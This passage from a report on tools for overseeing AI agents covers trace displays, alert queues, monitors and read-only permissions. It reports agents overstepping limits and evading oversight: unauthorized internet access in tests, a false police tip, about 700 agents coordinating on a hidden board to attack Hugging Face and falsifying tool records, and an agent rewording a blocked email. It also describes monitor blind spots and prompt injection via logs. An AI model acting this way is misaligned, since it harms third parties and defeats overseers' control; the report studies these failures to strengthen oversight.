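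The paper's averages imply that accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the checklist because participants rejected fewer right answers, not because they caught more wrong ones. Correct verdicts rose from 35 to 37 out of 48, but participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. With the checklist, people who missed an error were also more confident than people who caught one.

The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand and followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. That was a sensible way to imitate a real product, which would often have little other information to use. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which would have narrowed any gap between the displays.

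### Finding a fact and judging the work

Other studies report much bigger improvements. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for watching and steering several agents at once, with a feed, a timeline, a debugging log and a view of the agents' terminal commands. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, one viewed in AgentGUI and the other in the standard dashboard for the same agent. With AgentGUI, the average time per question fell from 145 to 90 seconds, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. Some of the gain in accuracy is due to one participant who scored 50% with the standard dashboard. Time fell most for questions about the files the agent had produced.

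Yan and colleagues tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a tree, on 20 people. Accuracy rose from 76% with the agent's ordinary log to 95% with VibeTrace, and time per question fell from 99.7 to 44 seconds. Jyu and colleagues had five people search 25 runs for particular features, and the share of correct answers rose from 8% with a command-line viewer to 84% with the researchers' graphs. Everyone used the command-line viewer first, so practice favored the graphs. The tasks also favored the graphs. For example, one task was to find a run in which a tool had returned more than 20,000 characters.

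These results are compatible with the Microsoft ones because the participants had different tasks. Every quiz question in the AgentGUI study had an answer in the trace, and participants were even told where to look. An equivalent question about the aquarium would be "Which page did the agent take the adult price from?", which a good display helps people answer quickly. "Is the saving correct?" is harder to answer because the reader has to know that a youth price exists, that residents have their own prices, and that the agent should have looked for both. The trace may not contain any of this information.

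VibeTrace's questions were closer to real checking because some were about where an error was or what had caused it. But readers could tell from a question about an error's location that there was one, which someone returning to a finished run would not know in advance.

In the study of Atlas, all 14 researchers preferred its tree for understanding what the agent had decided and why. But when they had to judge whether the findings contradicted each other or addressed the research goal, some found the tree about as useful as an ordinary chat window.

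*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising coding agents, distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly did to look for evidence beyond the agent's first output. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed an error that the researchers had planted. In the Microsoft comparison, perceived oversight went up but effective oversight did not change, at least for wrong answers. A company testing its own dashboard should therefore plant errors and count how many of them people catch, because the checklist would have scored better on a satisfaction survey.

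### Does a visible process make oversight possible?

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) argue in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* that transparency gives people the visibility they need to understand, monitor, guide and audit an agent. An experiment by Wang and Wang, described in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), suggests that people do need this visibility. The participants guided a coding agent but could see only what its programs displayed, and the agent did not fully complete any task. People could tell that something was wrong but not what, because many different faults inside a program can produce the same symptom on the screen.

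It is a further step to say that visibility is enough. Getting from a visible process to a corrected mistake takes four premises:

1. The display matches what the agent did.
2. The reader finds the step that matters.
3. The reader recognises that the step is wrong.
4. The reader can and does put it right.

The pizza order and the coding agent that reported passing tests show that the display doesn't always match what happened. Both errors were in text the model wrote. Zhu and Cai call an agent's success verifiable only if people can check it with evidence from outside the model's own narrative. Most feeds mix such evidence with the model's text, putting the agent's description of a click next to the software's record of it. A designer could fix much of this by giving the two visibly different styles.

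Better displays help most with finding the step that matters, as the AgentGUI and VibeTrace results show. Finding that step is harder when someone watches the agent live. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked in the seller's favor. The screen showed the agent's plan on one side and its actions on the other. Eight participants described switching between the two sides and often missing actions as the page changed. They also tended to look only where the agent went, and one said of the products on offer, "I did not even see other ones."

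People reading a trace have the most trouble recognising that a step is wrong. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people why they had accepted a wrong answer, six of the 12 in the comparison of three displays said the process seemed reasonable. Often it was reasonable. A careful person would also answer the aquarium question by looking up the ticket and pass prices and subtracting. The agent made its error in carrying out one of those steps, and a flowchart doesn't show how a step was carried out. A flowchart of the customer email would look even better, because it would include a policy check and a manager's approval.

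A sensible process is still some evidence of a right answer, and participants also used the process to find real errors, such as a criterion the agent had skipped. But today's agents nearly always produce a sensible-looking plan, so a reader learns little from seeing one. *Waypoint* (2026), a study of planning with coding agents, cites earlier findings that plausible plans can lead to misplaced trust and that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is correct.

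What counts as wrong can also be unclear. Three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and they wanted different fixes: the average price, the highest price, or weekend prices only. A display can't settle which fix is right, but it can show people that they have a choice to make.

People can sometimes avoid harm without recognizing the problem. In Tang and colleagues' study, supervised agents avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulative design more often than people working alone did. They did equally well on four and worse on two. Yet people noticed fewer of these designs when supervising. They often stopped the agent simply because it had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This benefit of showing the agent's process depends on its behavior looking odd, so it doesn't help when the agent guesses a price in the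 middle of a sensible plan.

Even a reader who sees the problem may not correct it. Two participants asked for the aquarium's resident prices, and both times the agent failed to apply them. Another noticed that the agent was not on the official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. People delegate a task to save effort, so they will often decline to do part of it themselves to check the agent's work.

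The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Cheng and colleagues want. A visible process lets a motivated reader who already suspects a problem track it down. A company can't assume that anyone will become suspicious just because a readable trace exists.

### Making errors harder to miss

One solution is to show what the agent failed to find. For the aquarium, the display could show "youth price: not found" in place of the price and give the saving as a range. Participants asked for this, and one ranked the checklist first because no other design showed what was missing. Tang and colleagues suggest marking on the web page which parts the agent read and which options it considered. That would also help people notice sources the agent never opened, the kind of gap that a list of actions is worst at revealing.

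Marking assumptions is a similar idea, and it did help some participants find errors. Assumptions need marking because they can be arbitrary in ways few readers would guess. When asked about the Seattle Children's Museum, Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington. When asked the same question about the aquarium, it consistently assumed that they didn't, probably because the museum lists all its prices on one page while the aquarium makes residents tick a box.

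A list of assumptions can also reassure people too much. In the controlled study, two participants worried that a very short list meant something was missing. Their worry was justified, because the software that writes the list can overlook an assumption just as the agent did. Putting the assumptions that most affect the answer first would help, as would letting the reader edit one and see the new total.

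Linking claims to evidence has more experimental support. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers about documents using either source passages or an AI-written explanation. Both made checking more efficient without reducing accuracy. But compared with having only the document, the explanations increased people's reliance on the AI, while the passages decreased it. A link should therefore lead to the ticket page or the tool's output, not to more of the agent's prose.

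Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish claims about actions from claims about outcomes. A claim about an action, such as "I edited the file", can link to the edit, while a claim about an outcome, such as "the tests pass", has to link to the action that checked it. If the log contains no such action, the interface should flag the claim. This flag would have caught the agent that never ran its tests. It wouldn't catch a link to the ticket price for the wrong day, and several of the Microsoft participants accepted wrong answers because they saw evidence on the screen, without opening all of it.

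The remaining proposal is to make people check something before they can accept the answer, using prompts that researchers call cognitive forcing functions. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), these prompts reduced overreliance on AI in earlier experiments, but often also reduced usability and satisfaction. Forming a view before seeing the AI's may matter most. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers made them much more accurate where the AI was right, but gave no meaningful gain where it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers did not show this imbalance.

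An aquarium display could force a check by asking the reader to enter the youth price from the ticket page before it reveals the agent's figure. Anyone who tried would find that the agent's page had no youth price. For the customer email, the interface could ask the manager to mark any private details in the draft before it shows her that the draft passed the policy check. Like requests for approval, such prompts belong only where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues leave them to future work, so their studies don't show whether a forced check would have helped people catch more than 13 of the 24 errors.

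## How problems in the log get noticed

A forced check works only after somebody has opened the trace. Nobody opened the trace of the customer email until the recipient complained, although a good log would have held all eight events by then. Noticing a problem means that someone who can act on it sees the event and understands that it is a problem. Storage is cheap, but people have limited time to review what is stored, so a company that records nearly every event can still easily miss most of the problems.

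An *alert* is a signal that asks a person to look at a particular run or event. A *false alarm* is an alert about a run in which nothing was wrong. A *missed case* is a run that had a problem but set off no alert. *Detection delay* is the time from an event until someone responsible recognizes it as a problem. It includes the time an alert waits in a queue, so a company that measures only how fast its software raises alerts will underestimate the delay. *Reporting delay* is any further time it takes to tell the people affected.

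### One reviewer and 5,000 runs a day

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's agents complete 5,000 runs a day, and 1 in 1,000 contains a serious problem, so there are five bad runs a day. A monitoring program flags 90% of the bad runs and 2% of the good ones. One reviewer can read 40 traces a day, at twelve minutes each.

On an average day the program flags 4.5 bad runs and about 100 good ones. The share of alerts that are real is therefore

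4.5 / (4.5 + 0.02 × 4,995) ≈ 4.3%.

The program wrongly flags only 2% of good runs, but more than 95% of its alerts are false alarms because good runs outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1.

The reviewer can open 40 of the 104 alerts that arrive each day, so the queue grows by 64 a day. After 30 days it holds about 1,900 alerts. If she opens them in order of arrival, a new alert will wait 48 working days, even if the software raised it within seconds of the event.

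The table compares some alternatives, assuming that she doesn't know which alerts are the most serious.

| What chooses the traces | Alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real | Bad runs she opens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of 40 runs | None | Not applicable | 0.04 |
| Program flags 90% of bad runs, 2% of good | 104 | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Program flags 99% of bad runs, 2% of good | 105 | 4.7% | 1.9 |
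| Program flags 60% of bad runs, 0.5% of good | 28 | 10.7% | 3.0 |
| Program flags 90% of bad runs, 0.5% of good | 29 | 15.3% | 4.5 |

A reviewer can see more bad runs with a program that catches 60% of them than with one that catches 99%, if she has time to read all of the first program's alerts but only a fraction of the second's. Once there are more alerts than she can read, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more bad runs. Ranking the alerts by seriousness would also help, if the ranking is accurate.

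She may open a bad run without recognizing that it is bad. If she caught errors at the same rate as people in the Microsoft comparison of displays, she would recognize only 2.4 of the 4.5 bad runs in the last row.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a backlog of this kind from spring 2026, though it involved training environments (the practice tasks on which a model learns) rather than runs. Automated monitors flagged environments that were broken or that rewarded cheating, and a person had to decide whether each flag was correct. Flawed environments began to arrive faster than people could filter or fix them. Anthropic froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It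 is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. That should reduce wrong dismissals, but each flag will probably take longer to close, so the monitors also need to become more precise.

### Rules, samples and AI readers

A fixed rule raises an alert whenever an event matches a condition, such as an email to a customer with no approval on record. Rules run quickly and take little compute, and a reviewer can see at once why one fired. They work best when the agent acts through structured tools. Zhu and Cai point out that a structured call names the operation and its arguments, which makes it easier to check than the same operation done through a general interface. A rule that matches "send email" calls may miss an email the agent sends by clicking a button on a webmail page.

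Rules can also be far too sensitive. At the rate Shah and Kathrotia reported for general rules, the invented company would get almost 1,500 false alarms a day. And a rule covers only the problems somebody anticipated.

Random sampling can catch problems nobody predicted, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. The reviewer would come across a bad run about every 25 days if she read 40 random runs a day. In a month, 150 bad runs would take place, and there would be a 30% chance that none were among the 1,200 she read, so a month in which she finds no bad runs is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

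Sampling runs is still worthwhile, because people can estimate the number of missed cases only by reading some runs that set off no alert. Sampling also helps people find problems that no single trace can reveal. Langer and colleagues, discussing software that matches people to jobs, distinguish individual risks from aggregate ones such as long-term discrimination. A pattern across several hundred applicants may be strong evidence of discrimination even though one rejection proves little.

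When there are millions of long traces, AI models have to do most of the first reading. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts (traces in text form) after discovering that its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The test environments were supposed to be sealed but were mistakenly connected to the internet. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (just under 2%) for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Finding known cases is a sensible test of a search, but Claude would never have seen a bad run that the first scan missed.

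An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic came across this set in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found an incident that had happened about seven months earlier, in January. No alert had prompted the first search either. According to a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The earliest incident known when the letter was written dated from April.

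Finding the faulty step in a run is harder than flagging that the run went wrong. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 148 agent traces whose errors had been marked by people. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% at identifying both the location and type of an error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied failed runs involving several agents. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but no method found the decisive step more than 14.2% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

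More recent evidence suggests that AI readers also tend to accept the agent's own account. Anthropic tested several monitors on its three main incidents after they had happened. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior, but a monitor that reads transcripts later, including the model's reasoning, missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor concluded that nobody was being harmed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the same tendency in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often gave accounts that favored the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that the action was deceptive.

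Removing the reasoning altogether would be a mistake, since the monitor in OpenAI's 2025 experiment caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning. But Anthropic also found that fresh copies of the model involved in the worst incident were much more likely to take the evidence as a sign of a real system when they saw each tool result alone. One reader could therefore see the whole trace and another only the tool calls and results, and the interface could alert a person whenever the two disagree. Anthropic did not test this design.

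### Asking before the action

An approval request is an alert that arrives before the agent acts. If the person reads it properly, the detection delay is zero and they can prevent the harm. But when most requests are harmless, people develop approval fatigue and stop reading them.

When Anthropic introduced an automatic approval mode for its coding agent in 2026, it reported that users approved 93% of permission requests. That figure doesn't show whether users were paying attention, because if only 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9%. A company could find out by planting harmless requests that users ought to refuse, just as it could plant errors in a dashboard. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and the same caution applies to an approve button.

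Supervision also changes with experience. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with long experience. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They still supervised the agent, but had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Some of the difference may come from which users stay with the product.

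Software can do part of the job. After the security incidents, Anthropic built a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and suspect) for its tests. When the classifier detects an attempt to escape the test environment or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. People then see only the suspect actions. A false alarm also does more harm, because it stops a legitimate run instead of taking up twelve minutes of a reviewer's time.

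### The false police tip

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model filled in the form, posing as someone who had seen a person matching the description. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, includes this among several cases of models submitting sensitive forms or working around restrictions, and describes their real-world impact as minimal.

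The model sent the tip on July 18. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police first learned of it when Anthropic told them on October 7, the Wednesday before the story appeared. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the delay as two months, as the police did, but the two dates are 81 days apart. The 81 days cover both detection and reporting, and the police called the delay in both "unacceptable".

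Two organizations had a record of the event, and for weeks neither noticed it. A rule based on the model's instructions would not have helped, because they didn't prohibit submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that they prohibited only logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. Anthropic acknowledged in August that, apart from some high-risk tests, it generally ran automated reviews after the fact on a sample of test transcripts, which might not have included this one. That month it also searched recent tests for escapes from the test environment by unreleased models. That search probably didn't cover Haiku 4.5, which had been on sale since 2025.

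The most useful dashboard for shortening the delay would probably have listed everything the agents sent to websites outside the company, such as forms, uploads and messages, with the recipient and the exact text. This is an inference, because nobody has rerun the incident with a different screen. Anything sent to police, courts, hospitals or emergency services would have appeared first. The software would not have needed to judge whether a tip was true. A person who saw "I may have information regarding this case" next to the name of a police website would have understood the problem in seconds.

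That depends on the list being short. If the test submitted thousands of forms a day, the reviewer would again face a long queue, and it would be better to hold any form addressed to the police until a person approved it. For the reporting delay, the dashboard could show each confirmed incident with the date of discovery and whether the company had told the people affected. Managers could then see a delay, but someone would still have to act on it.

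### The agents' message board

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July 2026. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from each other, but METR found that about 1,200 had been exchanging messages on an unauthorized board and about 700 took part in the attack. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI on access terms they had agreed with the company.

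They had two main records. One was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

At first METR worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were useful for studying the attack, but METR couldn't tell from them how many agents saw the board and didn't take part. OpenAI later added 1,196 transcripts, some overlapping with the first set, by searching for any mention of the board's location. METR then checked for gaps by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity,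 and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it, because many had pieces missing.

Nobody could read all this in six days, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of computing credits. The agents produced more than a thousand pages, which were also hard to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain. It could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it, though it saw no specific case of this.

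Several other questions stayed open:

- **Whether the board was complete.** OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the messages in any important way, but can't exclude it.
- **Whether the transcripts were accurate.** About 7% contained tool calls that agents had falsified. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, and more careful falsification would have been harder to detect.
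- **How many agents wanted to falsify their records.** A strict classifier gave at least 20%, and looser criteria gave about 50%.
- **Why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12.** METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs.

The transcripts also lacked a timestamp for each action, so METR had to reconstruct the times and check its method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI.

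The first warning came on July 4, when agents overloaded a shared internal system and caused an outage, which led to a security investigation the next day. The agents had gained administrator access to the system on June 26 and were already leaving each other messages there, so the access went undetected for at least nine days. OpenAI has said that agents had been using boards of this kind in training since May, so the messaging probably went undetected for more than a month. OpenAI replaced the system on July 6 and approved new runs on July 7. The main board started on the evening of July 8, and the attack lasted until July 13, when Hugging Face cut off access.

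A dashboard that showed one run at a time would probably not have helped much, although this too is inference. Each trace would have shown only one agent making odd use of a shared system, among tens of thousands of runs. A more useful screen would have listed each shared system with the number of agents writing to it and the number reading what other agents had written. If agents are supposed to be isolated, the second number should be zero, so an alert would not need a finely tuned threshold. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. An alert at that point would have come about two days before agents first extracted files from Hugging Face's servers.

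How much the two days would have helped depends on the response. After the outage, OpenAI had an investigation, a new system and a fix for the flaw that had given agents administrator access, but agents were messaging each other again within a day of the restart.

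## What read-only access means

An early alert about OpenAI's message board would have helped only if the person who saw it could act on it. Most people who look at an agent's activity don't need that power, so dashboards often give them read-only access, which lets them see the activity but not change the agent, its surroundings or its log. Products use the term more loosely. It can mean any of four claims, and a company told that a product is "read-only" should ask which of them are true.

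| Claim | What it rules out | How it can fail when the others hold |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer cannot command the agent | Sending it messages, approving its actions, stopping it | A chat box below the trace passes the viewer's question to the agent, which acts on it with its own permissions |
| The viewer's credentials cannot change the agent's surroundings | Using the same password or access token in another program to alter files or databases | The screen has no buttons, but the token behind it can also run programs on the host |
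| Looking does not alter the run | Any difference between a watched run and an unwatched one | A live view of the agent's browser slows the host until a web page times out |
| The viewer cannot edit the log | Deleting, rewriting or relabeling events | A viewer with no power over the agent can delete its traces |

Monitoring tools for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, routinely hold a permission that covers only "get" requests, which normally fetch information. Security researchers used this permission to run commands inside other people's programs without leaving a log (Kubernetes, 2026). Kubernetes checked the "get" request that opened a connection but didn't check again before accepting commands over it. Its documentation now warns that this "is not a read-only permission". A new release offers narrower permissions for reading measurements and logs,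 but the old one still works, so companies have to replace it themselves.

A person may also be able to control an agent without being able to delete its record. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, users can redirect a coding agent that runs in GitHub's cloud, but they can only archive the session afterwards, not delete it.

Monitoring can alter a run to varying degrees. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for agent runs that adds about half a millisecond to each call it intercepts, plus a fixed overhead that averaged 4.56 seconds per run in one set of measurements. This overhead is negligible over three hours but not for a command that should finish in one second. It is present whether or not anybody opens the dashboard. Designers can keep viewing from adding much to it by loading the dashboard from the stored log instead of the host where the agent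 is working.

### Why viewers should start without control

The argument for making access read-only by default depends on most viewers only needing to look. An auditor, a colleague or a developer looking for a fault can do nearly all of their work from the record. The main exception is the user who gave the agent its task and often has to correct it. This premise comes more from common sense than from measurement, and it's false for a small team in which everyone runs their own agents.

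The argument also assumes that someone could steal any extra power, misuse it or use it by mistake. Suppose each account has a 1% chance of being stolen each year, independently of the others. If five people can steer a company's agents, the chance that a thief gains control of the agents within a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. If a hundred people can, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

This reasoning works only if the software enforces the limit. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that in earlier versions of NovaFabric, someone with read permission could obtain the server's own token and become an administrator. OSV's *GHSA-4f8g-77mw-3rxc* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a milder flaw in OpenClaw, a program for running one's own AI agents. Requests declared as read-only could receive write permission once inside the system. The developers fixed both flaws. Even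 with such flaws, read-only access is safer than full control, because an attacker needs a flaw to exploit as well as an account.

The last premise is that a company can give a viewing tool to more people if the tool can do less. GitHub, for example, shows cloud sessions to anyone with access to the repository (the project's store of code). The premise holds for harm that viewers could do by acting, but not for harm from what they read. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* warns that permission to view other people's sessions exposes complete transcripts, including all tool output. For the customer email, each new viewer would be another person reading customer records. So the argument supports giving new viewers no control until they need it, but not showing every trace to everyone.

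### A separate stop control

An overseer who sees an agent emailing the wrong customers has to be able to stop it. Article 14 of the European AI Act requires this ability for high-risk systems. A person with strictly read-only access can't stop an agent, so they can't be the only overseer of one that could do serious harm.

Stopping an agent takes much less power than steering it. A company can give overseers a separate permission to pause or end a run without letting them message the agent, approve its actions, widen its permissions or restart it. Someone who stole such an account could interrupt work, which might be expensive, but couldn't make the agent email anyone.

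Permission to stop an agent needs its own check because even stopping an agent can do damage. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer records may leave some of them missing from both the old location and the new one. OpenClaw had trouble with this check twice in the spring of 2026. In March, OSV's *GHSA-9p93-7j67-5pc2* (2026) reported that the web address for ending a session treated any logged-in caller as a possible administrator. Eleven days later, OSV's *GHSA-5hff-46vh-rxmw* (2026) reported that callers with read-only permission could still use the same address to end a running agent's session. The developers repaired both faults.

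Each use of the stop control should create an event in the log. The eight fields of the Agent Flight Recorder describe actions the agent proposes, so a stop by a person needs its own record of who pressed the button, on which run, what the agent was doing, when the person pressed it, and when the agent halted. Those two times can differ. On GitHub, an agent finishes its current tool call before it follows a new instruction from the user, and a stop control could work the same way. If the manager presses Stop at 14:32:05 and an email already in progress goes out a second later, the log should show that she pressed Stop first and the software was too slow to halt the email.

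How many people should have permission to stop an agent depends on how much harm a mistaken stop would do. If the agent collects recipes, every viewer could reasonably have the permission, because restarting is easy. If it makes payments, a company would probably want to give fewer people the permission and have a tested way of halting between payments. Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. When someone stops an agent on GitHub, any code it has already added to the repository stays there.

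### Combined tools

Some designers think people should be able to correct an agent on the same screen where they watch it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee whose agent is booking her a shuttle to work. She watches the agent's browser, pauses the agent, clicks on a different seat there, and lets the agent carry on. With a viewing-only tool, she would have to find the run again in another program and describe the seat in words. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that people have to find and define a problem before they can correct it. Whoever has just found the problem in the trace is usually best placed to fix it. Zhao and colleagues criticize tools that display a run but offer no way to redirect it.

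Zhao and colleagues built AgentGUI, an interface that lets the user interrupt an agent with a message or edit its task. A second AI model, called the manager, can also check the work and write a report, which the agent reads before it resumes. They tested the manager on a task that required an agent to produce 15 files from made-up patient records, running each of four model sizes 50 times. After one check, the completion rate rose from 10% to 26% for the smallest model, from 54% to 70% and from 44% to 78% for the middle two, and from 92% to 98% for the largest.

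These figures are weak support for combined screens. No person steered the agents, and Zhao and colleagues leave live human steering to future work. The scoring program checked whether the files existed, not whether they were good. Some of the improvement may also come from giving the agent another turn. The experiment suggests that feedback helps small models finish, but that would be equally true if the feedback came from a separate program.

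The argument from the shuttle booking is better, and it doesn't conflict with read-only access, because a screen can show controls that a user isn't permitted to use. GitHub's *View and manage agent sessions from issues and projects* (2026) describes a side panel in which people can follow an agent's progress, read its log and steer it. Someone with view-only access to a shared session can see the prompts, responses and file changes but can't steer. Designers can put the controls next to the events they affect and let each person use only some of them. The server has to check permission for every request, even if the button is hidden, because anyone can send a request without using the screen, as the OpenClaw flaws showed.

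Combining viewing and control on a single screen makes it easier to act by accident. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, a 2025 catalog of interface designs, lists "watch mode" and the transfer of control as separate patterns, and it would be sensible to keep them visibly separate even for a user who is allowed to do both. Every run could open in a viewing mode, with clicks reaching the agent's browser only after the user presses a "take over" button.

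### How two products divide the permissions

OpenClaw and GitHub both separate viewing from steering, but they treat stopping and deleting differently.

| Power | OpenClaw | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| See a run | A permission to read sessions, or a broader one that adds logs and diagnostics | Access to the repository for cloud sessions; for sessions on a user's own computer, only if the user shares them |
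| Redirect the agent | A write permission, either for one's own sessions or more generally | A prompt box, which people with view-only access can't use |
| Stop the agent | Comes with permission to write | A button separate from the prompt box |
| Delete the record | The session permissions never allow it; broader ones do | Impossible for cloud sessions, possible for local ones |

OpenClaw has further permissions for approving actions and for reading the secrets in its voice settings. It lists no permission that only allows stopping an agent, so an overseer who needs to stop one must also be able to give it work. GitHub's documentation describes a stop button but doesn't specify who may press it. Neither product's documentation describes the arrangement recommended here, in which an overseer can see everything relevant and stop the run but do nothing else.

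OpenClaw's read permission also has exceptions. People who hold it can still change their own display name and connect their own GitHub account. These changes are harmless to a run, but a company should read the list of exceptions before relying on the label. More seriously, anyone who connects over the web with the shared password gets the full default set of permissions, even if they request fewer.

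NovaFabric is stricter about new features. Its server refuses any request that isn't on a list of classified operations, even from an administrator. If a developer forgets to classify a new button's operation, the button won't work, rather than giving users access they shouldn't have. NovaFabric also has an audit permission that lets auditors see audit records and everything an ordinary viewer can see, but nothing else, so they don't need an administrator's account.

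### When looking is not harmless

Access to a trace isn't read-only in any useful sense if the trace displays a working password, for example because the agent typed it into a command. The viewer's account still can't change anything, but the viewer can use the password to log in to the other system and change it from there. A company should therefore treat a credential in a trace as a permission granted to everyone who can open that trace. Software that finds and masks secrets helps, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that NovaFabric's scanner works from known patterns and misses passwords and several kinds of access token. It's safer to keep passwords out of the model's text altogether. The harness can insert the password after the model has chosen the call, and record only which password it used. If a password does appear on a screen, the company should change it, because somebody may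 have copied it before it was masked.

A "replay" button is dangerous because someone reading a trace will probably expect it to show the steps again, as a video player would, while a developer may expect it to run them again. If one of the steps was a payment, running it again means the company pays twice. Magentic-UI uses a clearer label, "Run plan", for the button that repeats a saved task.

NovaFabric has separate modes for the two meanings. One only displays the record. Another reruns the original program using the recorded answers from models and tools, and by default it aborts if the program requests something that isn't in the record. When a tool call has no recorded answer, the software actually runs it only if the operator has already allowed that class of effect. NovaFabric reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them, so a payment made by a route it doesn't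 intercept could still go out.

Some systems also guard against repeated requests with an idempotency key, a unique label that lets a server recognize a request it has already handled. OpenClaw requires one for every operation with side effects. The key protects against a double click, but not against a replay that generates a new key, because the server would treat it as a new payment. In a viewer's dashboard, "replay" should therefore only redraw stored events. Running them again is a command, which needs a different name and permission to steer.

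The third case is a dashboard with an AI assistant that answers questions about the logs. Much of the text in a log comes from outside sources, such as customers, web pages and other companies' services. A customer could write a line in an email telling the assistant to forward the day's records somewhere. When the agent reads the email, the log stores it, and the assistant reads it there when a manager asks for a summary of the day's problems. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text it was only supposed to read as instructions. If the assistant can send email or restart agents, the manager's read-only question may trigger an action that she neither requested nor had permission to take.

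*LogJack* (2026) tested eight models on this kind of attack through cloud logs and found that filters on the incoming text failed to detect it. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), which describes a tool that writes small programs to search logs, suggests several layers of protection: running the programs in a sealed environment, removing suspicious text, having a person review each program before it touches an important log, and comparing the results of repeated attempts. These are worth having, but limiting what a successful attack could do is more dependable. An assistant that reads logs should have no tools that change anything or send data out, and it should never have access to more than the person asking can see. The manager can use her own controls to act on its answer.

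The contents of a log can mislead ordinary software too. NovaFabric treats the files from a finished run as untrusted, partly because an agent could leave a link in them that points to a private file elsewhere on the computer. If the export program followed the link, it would copy the private file into the package for the auditor. NovaFabric therefore refuses to export a record that contains such a link.

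Finally, an agent may be able to read its own dashboard. In AgentGUI this is partly deliberate, since the agent resumes by reading the manager's report. This works well for correcting an agent but poorly for monitoring it, because an agent that can see which events raise alerts, or which runs a reviewer has marked as suspicious, can learn how to avoid being flagged. In the customer email example, the agent reworded its draft after learning only that a rule had blocked it. If it could also read the reviewer's notes, it could do this more effectively, and the reviewer would have changed the run by writing them.

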